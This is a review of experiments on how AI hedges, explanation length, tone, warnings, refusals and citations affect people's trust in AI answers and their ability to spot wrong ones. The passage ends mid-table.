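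Further tests on the models suggest why uncertainty was such a poor guide. When the researchers made instructions vaguer, the models made more errors and became more uncertain. When the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the intended one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% but uncertainty barely changed. The models often moved their probability to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones. They were then almost as sure of that piece as they would have been of the right one, so a hedge based on uncertainty will miss mistakes of this kind.

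Hedges can work better where a model's confidence is more informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people judged how likely a language model was to have answered multiple-choice or trivia questions correctly. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (0.75 to 0.78 on the same scale as AUROC). The researchers varied whether an explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then simulated a system that matches this wording to its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. In that simulation, people's estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

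Even so, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could now tell when the model was likely to be wrong, but did not know enough to find the right answer themselves.

### How far the puzzle result applies

Participants judged recordings, so their choices had no consequences. A person in a live game might ask more questions, or might learn from early mistakes that the Worker is unreliable. Participants also only said whether they would accept a move, which is not quite the same as accepting it.

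The task was also visual, and participants had the target in front of them, so they could quickly check a detail like "anticlockwise spiral" against the picture. Someone reading about an obscure architect has to open a reference page to find out whether he moved to Paris in 1950.

The added descriptions were also accurate, because the researchers described the piece that the Worker had actually placed. A model describing its own moves might get them wrong. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, the older OpenAI model that made the recorded moves, rose from 52.9% to 66.0% when the researchers replaced the pictures of the board and pieces with written descriptions, so some of its errors probably came from misreading the pictures. A model that mistakes an anticlockwise spiral for a clockwise one would presumably describe it as clockwise, and this precise but false message would reassure the Helper even more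 than a vague one.

The Worker was also vague out of habit rather than by design. A product that was vague only about its doubtful claims would be different, because its vagueness would show which claims were doubtful, at least to readers who knew it worked this way.

It is not clear that newer models are less likely to proceed without asking for clarification. The researchers replayed the recorded instructions to three models and counted how often each asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5, released in 2026, on only 6.2%. As instructions became vaguer, the newer models held back more often than GPT-4.1, but holding back does not tell the Helper what is unclear.

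The size of the overestimate depends on how often the AI was wrong. If 78% of its moves had been correct, an average rating of 77.6 would have been almost exactly right. People would still not have known which moves to reject, though, and their low discrimination between correct and incorrect moves would probably carry over to a more accurate system better than the 41-point gap would.

### Longer explanations of the same answers

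*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that longer explanations did not lower people's confidence in wrong answers, which suggests that precision doesn't always make people more critical. In the experiment on wording, 179 people each judged 40 answers from one of three now-old models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen hard questions, so the models were right on only about 50% to 63%.

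The explanations came in three lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model and the questions, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The answer stayed the same across all three, so any change in confidence came from the explanation.

Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than the bare statements did. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, and a factor above 10 counts as strong evidence. It was 25 for long against short explanations, and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements.

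The extra reasoning did not help people judge the answers. Their score for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, where 0.5 is guessing. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.23, which means the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The researchers suggest that people took length as a sign of quality and did not think hard about the content.

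Participants had little other basis for judging the model's answers. With GPT-3.5's help, they answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 52% for the model alone. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who thought they knew a subject well were not reliably better at judging the model's answers on that subject.

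This kind of explanation is also poor evidence about whether the answer is right. The models had to explain an answer they had already chosen, and the researchers conjecture that a model in this position produces whatever text best fits that answer. If so, explanations of wrong answers would be about as fluent and assertive as explanations of right ones. A precise description of a puzzle piece, by contrast, changes when the piece changes.

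*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and skill. In this small study, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some of the extra confidence may have come from practice, since the explanations came second. But the small gain in accuracy suggests that people learned little about the model.

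### Detail, tone and persuasion

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied both the detail and the tone of AI responses. They asked 304 people in the United States how strongly they believed a series of claims, then showed them an AI response to each claim and asked again. Half of the claims were factual and half were opinions. A low-detail response contained one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a high-detail response contained at least two of each. The tone was hedged, plain or emphatic.

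Detail made the responses more persuasive. In the statistical model, high detail moved people an estimated 3.72 points further towards the AI's position, on a scale where the largest possible shift was 100. (The paper also reports an average shift of 11.6 for both levels of detail, apparently by mistake.) People were also more likely to switch sides after a detailed response, and thought it had influenced them slightly more.

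A plain tone, without hedges or emphatic phrases, was the most persuasive. It moved people 5.84 points further than a hedged tone did, while an emphatic tone moved them 3.42 points further than the hedged one. Only the plain tone made people significantly more likely to switch sides than the hedged tone did. Wu and colleagues suggest that sounding too sure can put people off.

In the factual task the AI was always right, so people who moved towards it became more accurate. The share of claims they judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The opinion task had no correct answer, so neither result shows overtrust. The experiment shows that detail persuades, but not whether it would have persuaded people of false claims just as easily. To find out, the researchers would have needed to include wrong responses at both levels of detail.

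The study also cannot show which kind of detail mattered, because citations, facts and statistics always increased together. A citation may persuade people for different reasons than a statistic does. Participants were told not to look anything up, so they could not use the citations to check the facts.

### Texts that AI models had retold a hundred times

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied what happens to information when AI models pass it along. They gave a text to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI. They repeated this 100 times, each time in a new session that contained only the latest version. The result was then rewritten for a human reader. For each type of text, about 200 people read either the original or a retold version.

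One text was an invented news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. Retelling shortened it from 195 words to about 50, and on average only about 9 of the 26 tracked details survived. Hedges, quotations and percentages were among the first details lost. People who read the original answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the retold version. Almost nobody in the second group could say how many jobs the project would create or which councillor had opposed it.

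Those readers did notice that something was missing. They rated the sufficiency of the information at 2.86 out of 7, significantly below the 3.49 for the original. In the biography experiment, the fall in perceived completeness was too small to detect among about 60 people. The two tasks differ in many ways, and a cut of three quarters is much easier to notice than a few bracketed gaps. Still, the result suggests that readers can notice when text is missing.

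In a different part of the study, which used short texts about artificial sweeteners, participants on average trusted retold texts more than originals. The researchers wrote ten versions with the same factual content, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly certain. Retelling moved all of them towards a moderately confident tone. Each participant read one tentative and one assertive text, either both original or both retold. Average trust in the tentative text was 3.56 out of 7 for the original and 4.30 for the retold version. Average trust in the assertive text was 3.19 for the original and 4.36 for the retold version.

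In Ghafouri and Ferrara's paper, the higher credibility ratings were for the sweetener texts and the poorer recall was for the news article, although the abstract mentions the two results together. The paper reports no credibility ratings for the article, so it gives no evidence that losing details made people trust it more. It also doesn't show that detail raises trust, because the researchers set out to vary the tone of the sweetener texts, not their factual content.

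The sweetener results do suggest that people prefer a measured tone, much as Wu and colleagues' participants did. Some of that preference is sensible, because the most extreme version called weight loss "a biological certainty" and readers ought to trust it more without that phrase. The gain in trust for the tentative text is harder to justify, because the retelling made it sound more certain without adding evidence.

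### When detail exposes errors and when it only impresses

The puzzle descriptions and the long explanations both added information to an AI's message without changing its answer, but they had opposite effects on people's confidence. The explanations were much longer, which may be part of the reason, but two other differences probably matter more.

A reader has to be able to check the detail. Puzzle participants could check it against the target in front of them and needed no special knowledge. People judging exam answers in physics or history mostly did not know the subject, so they could hardly tell a sound argument from a plausible but mistaken one.

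The detail also has to be different when the answer is wrong, because even an expert reader learns little from a detail that would be the same either way. A true description of the chosen piece meets this requirement, since choosing a different piece changes the description. A justification written to support an answer may not meet it. "I placed the pink spiral" doesn't meet it when there are two pink spirals, because the sentence fits both.

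This suggests that we should distinguish precision from length. The puzzle messages grew by only about five words, but those words identified the piece. A model could add a hundred words of general background on spirals, and the Helper still wouldn't know which piece it meant. It could also cut a long answer down to one exact claim and make it much easier to test.

The same reasoning applies to the architect example. "Paris in 1950" is easier to refute than "another country in the 1950s", but only for someone who opens the reference page. For a reader who never does, the exact city and year may simply make the claim sound more credible. None of these experiments gave people exact and vague versions of the same false claim while also varying whether they could check it. Such an experiment would show whether exact wording helps all readers spot false claims or only those who can and will check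 them.

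## Hedges, warnings and refusals

An AI system can also show a doubtful answer in full and say that it may be wrong. This could lower trust by making the system sound less capable, or raise trust by making it sound honest. In most experiments, expressing doubt lowered trust or left it unchanged. The main exception is a 2025 study of a word game, in which people trusted advice most when it sounded moderately unsure. But trust can rise or fall without people getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

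### First-person and impersonal hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference point. In its experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that were too hard for most people to answer from memory, using any source they liked. One group had no AI. The other three groups saw answers that the researchers had copied from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

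The first of these three groups saw answers that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In each of the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead. The first-person group saw phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the impersonal group saw phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same, including its links. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged.

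| Group | People | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in its answers (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Intention to use (1–5) | Own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 3.95 | 3.90 | 3.25 | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 3.66 | 3.86 | 2.91 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 3.80 | 4.00 | 3.36 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | – | – | – | 74.2% |

(For people without the AI, "agreed" means that they reached the same answer on their own.)

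First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the answers, their confidence in them and their intention to use the system, and made people more accurate. But trust, which the researchers measured with much the same questions as Do and Geyer, hardly changed. Whether hedging "lowered trust" therefore depends on whether a researcher defines trust as believing individual answers, wanting to use the system or thinking well of it.

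Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures compared with no hedges. The evidence that an AI should always hedge in the first person is still thin, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement, confidence or accuracy, only in their intention to use the system.

People clearly noticed the impersonal hedges, agreeing with 70.9% of the answers that carried one and 84.7% of those that did not. The group that saw no hedges agreed with 80.9% of answers, less than the 84.7%, which may be why the overall averages look so similar. People may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the answer was safe, which was also a concern in the puzzle study. Kim and colleagues did not test the difference between 84.7% and 80.9%, so it could be due to chance.

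The two wordings may also lead people to blame different things for the uncertainty. When the researchers asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. That could explain why only "I'm not sure" put people off using the system.

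### A hedge on true and false answers alike

Readers can't use randomly placed hedges to tell which answers are wrong. In an invented example of how this affects trust, a user receives 100 answers, 60 true and 40 false. Each hedge changes the chance that the user accepts the answer by ten percentage points.

| Hedging | Trust (1–5) | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Discrimination |
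|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 20 points |
| Every answer, and the user takes it as a warning | 3.0 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 points |
| Every answer, and the user takes it as honesty | 4.0 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 20 points |
| False answers only, and the user takes it as a warning | 3.2 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 30 points |

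When every answer carries a warning, trust falls and the user accepts four fewer false answers, but also rejects six more true ones and is no better at telling the two apart. A researcher who measured only trust and the number of false answers accepted would call the warning a success. If the user takes the warning as a sign of honesty, trust rises instead, but discrimination between true and false answers is still 20 points. Discrimination improves only when the warning appears on false answers alone.

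Lower trust makes the user's decisions slightly worse here. Without hedges, the user makes 64 right decisions, accepting 48 true answers and rejecting 16 false ones. When every answer carries a warning, the total falls to 62, because this AI is right more often than not. If only 40 of the 100 answers were true, the same warning would help slightly.

Villavicencio and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in real data when they shaded a model's less probable words in red to convey doubt. The shading instead raised agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. The gap between the two stayed at about 31 points, so people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A table in the same paper puts the rise for wrong answers at 11 points, which would mean they became slightly worse at it.

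The shading may have been a poor guide because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the probability of a word is different from the probability that the claim is true. For example, "illness" may get a low probability because "disease" would fit equally well, even if the claim is very likely to be true.

### Why random hedges still made people more accurate

Kim and colleagues also placed their hedges at random, yet people's answers improved. Call the share of right AI answers that people accept *h* and the share of wrong ones they accept *f*. Because the AI was right on half of the questions, and rejecting a wrong "yes" leaves only the correct "no", people's own accuracy was

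$$\tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-f)$$

Discrimination here is *h* − *f*, the difference between the two acceptance rates. If first-person hedges had lowered both rates equally, accuracy would have stayed the same. Accuracy rose by nearly nine points, so discrimination must have risen by roughly 18 points.

A further analysis of the same data shows where the gain came from, though the researchers treat it as exploratory. Its estimates come from separate statistical models, so they do not exactly match the overall figures.

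| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |

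Within the first-person group, discrimination was only about five points better on hedged answers than on unhedged ones. Most of this group's advantage over the group that saw no hedges appeared on unhedged answers. Seeing the AI sometimes express doubt may have made people more careful with all its answers.

Caution helped people because they could look things up. When an answer carried a first-person hedge, they were less likely to report using the AI's answer (57.4% against 73.2%) and more likely to report searching the internet (34.1% against 23.0%). One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." The hedge only prompted people to search, and they learned from the search whether the answer was right.

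People who had no AI were the most accurate group, at 74.2%, and took about a minute and a half per question, compared with just over two minutes for the groups with the AI. So first-person hedges mostly undid the harm of consulting an AI that was wrong half the time. They might be less useful, or even a nuisance, with a system that is right on 95% of questions, because nearly every random hedge would lead people to check a correct answer.

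### Scores for the whole answer or for each step

Showing doubt in more detail can also discourage checking. Villavicencio and colleagues compared the red shading with two other displays, using medical questions from the same collection that Kim and colleagues used. One was a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and the other was a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. Each group had 48 people.

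The bar and the diagram, both warnings about the AI, did not significantly change agreement. Both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 with the bar and 3.96 with the diagram, but neither significantly changed their confidence in the AI.

People who saw the diagram also checked less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty information. One of them said the AI tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without outside sources.

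People were replacing an independent check with scores based on the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. That would be fine if the scores were accurate, but such estimates are often overconfident in practice, so the researchers deliberately did not select answers with accurate scores. Relying on the scores did not measurably hurt people here, since accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. But it replaced the independent checking that seems to have made Kim and colleagues' hedges useful.

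The three displays looked different and calculated uncertainty differently, so the experiment cannot show that the level of detail caused these effects. A diagram that was just uglier or harder to read might also have made people check more.

### How much doubt to express

The word-game study is the most likely case of hedging raising trust without any gain in accuracy. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play Codenames with help from a language model. Players in this game use one-word clues to pick out words from a grid. The model's advice expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, in phrases ranging from "I'm sure that" to "It could be". Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when the advice expressed medium uncertainty.

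In their summary of the study, Xu and colleagues write that this held "regardless of accuracy", which suggests the pattern appeared both when the AI was good at the game and when it was bad. To claim that the trust was unearned, we would also need to know that the AI was equally accurate at all three levels of uncertainty, and the summary does not establish that. It also gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

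People also played better with moderately hedged advice, so the advice was more useful to them and some of the extra trust may have been earned, even if the partner's own guesses were no better than before. For these reasons, the study is better evidence that people can welcome some hedging than that hedging produces overtrust.

Participants in experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Ghafouri and Ferrara also favoured a measured tone. But in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, people's confidence rose with each step from low to medium to high certainty, according to UC Irvine's (2025) account of the research.

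The difference may lie in what people were judging. When a speaker says "I am sure" about an exam or trivia answer, that is direct evidence that the answer is right, at least if the speaker can tell when it is likely to be right. In Codenames, a clue often fits several words, so a partner who is certain every time sounds foolish. The same doubt that seems sensible there might seem evasive in response to a factual question, such as the boiling point of water.

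### Confident wording and the willingness to report errors

Wording can also change how critically people read an AI's answer without changing how much they trust it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" in a confident one.

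| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Tone significantly affected how often people reported an error, but not how far they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Error reporting differed little between the hedged and neutral versions, so the experiment is better evidence that confident wording discourages criticism than that hedged wording encourages it.

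Park and colleagues describe this as a fall in error detection. That may be too strong, because the percentages in the table appear to include people who reported errors in sound reasoning. People reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. The rates by tone are close to the average of all four, about 48%, while the average for the flawed explanations alone is about 58%.

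A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not there was one. That would be the reverse of what a warning on every answer does, and people would be no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers found that tone had the largest effect when the error was a missing step, which would be a real loss of that ability if the finding holds up. Reporting false alarms separately for each tone would help to settle the question.

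Most people in the experiment did not notice the missing steps. People who missed an error of any kind trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed an error trusted it much less (1.99).

### Warnings about AI in general

A hedge applies to one answer, but many products rely on a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 500 people read the same five sample AI conversations about health. For 116 of them, the only warning was that notice, shown under the conversations. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example.

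Trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard notice and 2.73 after the cards, a moderate and clearly significant drop. Cards about health risks lowered it further than cards about AI risks in general. Explaining how language models work, for instance that they generate text from probabilities, made no significant difference.

The cards did not make people feel more able to decide when to use AI for health questions. Their confidence in that decision was 3.85, not significantly different from 3.97 for people who saw only the notice. People who did better on a short test of AI knowledge were more confident after reading the cards, so a warning may be easier to act on if someone already understands the technology.

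It is hard to tell whether the lower trust was closer to what the AI deserved. Zhou and colleagues asked about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools", a category too broad to have one accuracy rate, and did not ask anyone to tell good health answers from bad ones. The people who read the cards also rated the importance of each risk just before rating their trust, which may have hinted at the expected response.

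People seem to have applied the warnings to some uses more than others, though. The warnings reduced their preference for AI over an ordinary search engine for medical questions and for managing a disability or illness, but not significantly for companionship or advice on healthy living. Distinguishing between tasks in this way may be useful even if people still cannot tell which medical answer is wrong.

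### Refusing to answer

A refusal goes further than a hedge because it admits doubt without giving an answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to repeated refusals. In the study, 599 people saw 18 questions with AI responses. Excluding refusals, half the responses were right and half were wrong. One group saw no refusals. The other four groups saw either two or four refusals, with or without a reason such as "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information".

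People in the groups with refusals were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals. They rated wrong answers about 0.8 points less accurate than right ones on a five-point scale, so their preference for wrong answers over refusals did not come from mistaking them for right ones.

When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had assigned the reasons at random, so they did not explain why a model had actually failed. People were happier with a made-up reason than with none, which suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of whether an explanation is honest.

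Although participants were dissatisfied with refusals, their final ratings of the system as a whole did not differ significantly among the five groups. These ratings covered 13 items, including whether the system was trustworthy and reliable. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the system 0.41 points higher if it never refused. They were also worse than others at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they may be the users who most need protection from false answers.

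People rated a system's answers as equally accurate whether or not it had refused other questions. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users did not take refusals as a sign that the system held its answers to a stricter standard.

But in this experiment the users were right. The researchers rotated refusals across the questions regardless of difficulty, and in every group half of the remaining answers were wrong. If the system had refused only when it was likely to be wrong, its remaining answers would have been more accurate and users would have had good reason to trust it more, though the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed the difference.

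This also explains how refusals could leave trust unchanged even though Do and Geyer's removals raised it. Those removals made the text more accurate, whereas random refusals brought no improvement for anyone to discover.

### Whether doubt leads to a better answer

Even a well-placed hedge helps only if the person can act on it. This was easy in Kim and colleagues' study because each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong one was left with the right one, and people could also check answers on the internet. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, well-matched wording did not improve people's own answers, perhaps partly because someone who correctly distrusts the AI on a four-option question still has to choose among the other three.

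In a small experiment from 2026, hedging did not help. A hesitant AI steered participants towards the wrong answer to a four-option question. They were no more accurate than a comparison group and, if anything, did slightly worse. The researchers suggested that the hesitation came across as humility and made the AI more persuasive.

This is weak evidence that hedging backfires. Two other groups in the experiment had only 42 and 30 people, and their results are consistent with one answer per person, so a quirk of a single question could have produced the pattern. The main test could detect only an improvement in accuracy from hesitant wording, and a small sample can miss a real improvement. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not tell whether participants had used the AI's answer or ignored it. Because the AI's suggestion was wrong, the experiment could not measure discrimination,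 which requires right answers as well.

The idea that humility can be persuasive is still worth testing. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected that the AI hedged "to appear more human" or to protect its credibility. Warren and colleagues found no significant sign of such an effect with a single chatbot answer, but someone who uses the same system every day could learn whether its hedged answers are wrong more often. To test that, researchers would need to let people use a system for weeks. Some users would see hedges more often on wrong answers, and others would see them at random. The researchers could then check whether only the first group learns to rely on the hedges.

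## Showing or hiding sources, reasoning and authorship

The main experiments mostly found that people trust answers with visible citations more, sometimes even when the citations are worthless. This is evidence against the idea that hiding information generally raises trust. But good sources can also help people reject wrong answers.

### Relevant, random and missing citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were small numbers that showed a web address only when someone moved the mouse over them.

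Of the people who saw citations, 110 got relevant ones and 87 got random ones taken from other participants' questions. The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for pages that matched what ChatGPT had already written, so even these were not the sources of its answers.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was significant, but the increase from one to five was not.

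Ding and colleagues also say in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for that is weaker. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random reduced this by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 for random citations over none. They do not report whether that gain differs significantly from zero, and it is not much larger than the standard errors of the two estimates used to calculate it (about 0.09 each). They also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

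Some of the 0.27-point penalty for random citations is probably a chance difference between the groups. Participants moved the mouse over a citation on only about 10% of the answers that had one, and on the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked identical. If the penalty came only from people who saw an irrelevant address, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly three points, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Random citations may therefore have raised trust almost as much as relevant ones.

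Participants also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. They chose which answers to check, so this correlation does not show that checking reduces trust. Someone who already doubted an answer had more reason to look at its source. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Sceptical people may also check more and give lower ratings throughout. To test whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to randomly assign which answers each person checks.

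After people looked at a random citation, their trust in the chatbot's next few answers did not fall significantly. Perhaps they did not recognise the address as irrelevant, or did not hold it against the chatbot.

### Links and highlighting in AI search

A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people in the United States the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, using nine queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same wording, but some people also saw the reference links, some saw highlighting that indicated uncertainty, and others saw only the text. They rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the average of these ratings was the measure of trust.

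Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was still narrowly significant when the researchers tested it by reshuffling people among the groups (p = .03).

Trust barely changed when one of an answer's links was bad. In seven of the nine answers, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a bad one, which was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. Because the other links still worked, this shows only that people do not penalise one bad link among several good ones. The experiment did not test whether an answer with only invented links would gain as much trust, although Li and Aral describe links as raising trust "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken".

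The inflation answer is better evidence of unearned trust. Google's AI listed spending increases and tax cuts as ways to fight inflation, when they are ways to fight deflation. One of its links led to an article about how governments fight deflation, and anyone who opened it would have had a good chance of spotting the mistake. Yet links significantly raised trust in this answer. The vaccine answer also contained an error, but links had no significant effect on trust in it, so only one question shows this pattern.

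Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Some highlighted answers had both colours and others had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for those with both. If each kind made up about half of the highlighted answers, nearly all of the drop came from those with only orange, and answers with both colours were trusted about as much as plain text. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the system's confidence is high or low, but they never tested green alone.

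Colours raised trust in the IBM companion study, where participants could compare them with the plain answer and the source text.

### Sources and wrong answers

Higher trust would do little harm if sources also helped people notice mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, with 308 people and a fictional AI called Theta. Theta answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water, and got half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all four combinations.

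| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Without supporting information, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The false answer therefore usually sounded more plausible.

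Adding sources to a bare answer cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 6, a significant difference. Participants' own accuracy rose from 44.5% to 52.6%. An explanation alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, just as longer explanations had raised confidence in the experiments on detail.

When the AI was wrong, adding sources led people to accept fewer of its answers, even though they rated its justifications higher (from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7) and felt more confident in their own final answers (from 4.92 to 5.43). A questionnaire alone would have shown the higher ratings but missed the drop in acceptance.

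Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could have. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time and otherwise accepted the AI's answer. The rate of correct answers was 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click and 19.5% for those who had none. People chose when to click, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference.

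In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it, and 29 that they had done so when there were no sources. One called the absence of sources "a red flag". Judging an answer by its lack of sources can mislead, because the researchers had removed sources from right and wrong answers equally.

The sources in this experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues report that all were real and relevant, and that their information was mostly accurate. They warn that broken or useless links would probably not help people and might harm them by making answers look more trustworthy.

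### Better and worse answers side by side

Sources may help more when people can compare two answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant documents and covered the subject well, while the other covered only one aspect or came from the model's memory alone. People judged each pair twice, first as plain text and then with notes on where each answer came from, whether its claims had support, or what it left out.

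People trusted the better of two answers more in 84 of 300 judgments without the notes and in 165 of 300 with them. In the remaining judgments, they either trusted the worse answer more or trusted both equally. Hiding the notes therefore made it harder to tell which answer deserved more trust.

The size of the improvement is weak evidence of how much ordinary citations help, though, because the notes did more than supply sources. One described the weaker answer as having "no traceable origin", which comes close to telling participants which answer to choose. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. The "better" answers had better sourcing or coverage, but were not necessarily more accurate.

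People's comments help explain why they so often passed over the better answer at first. They liked clear, practical answers and were impressed by specific examples, whether or not these were true. Several saw no need for sources on subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best. Łajewska and Balog suggest that systems should use sources mainly for factual subjects.

### How much indicators matter compared with being right

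The experiment by Warren and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how small these effects can be. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were seriously wrong. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

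Some screenshots had no indicator. Others showed source icons, a label of high or low confidence, a percentage, or sources combined with confident or doubtful wording. Participants rated their trust, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated their trust again.

The table gives the differences in trust as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

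| Comparison | When | Difference in trust (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
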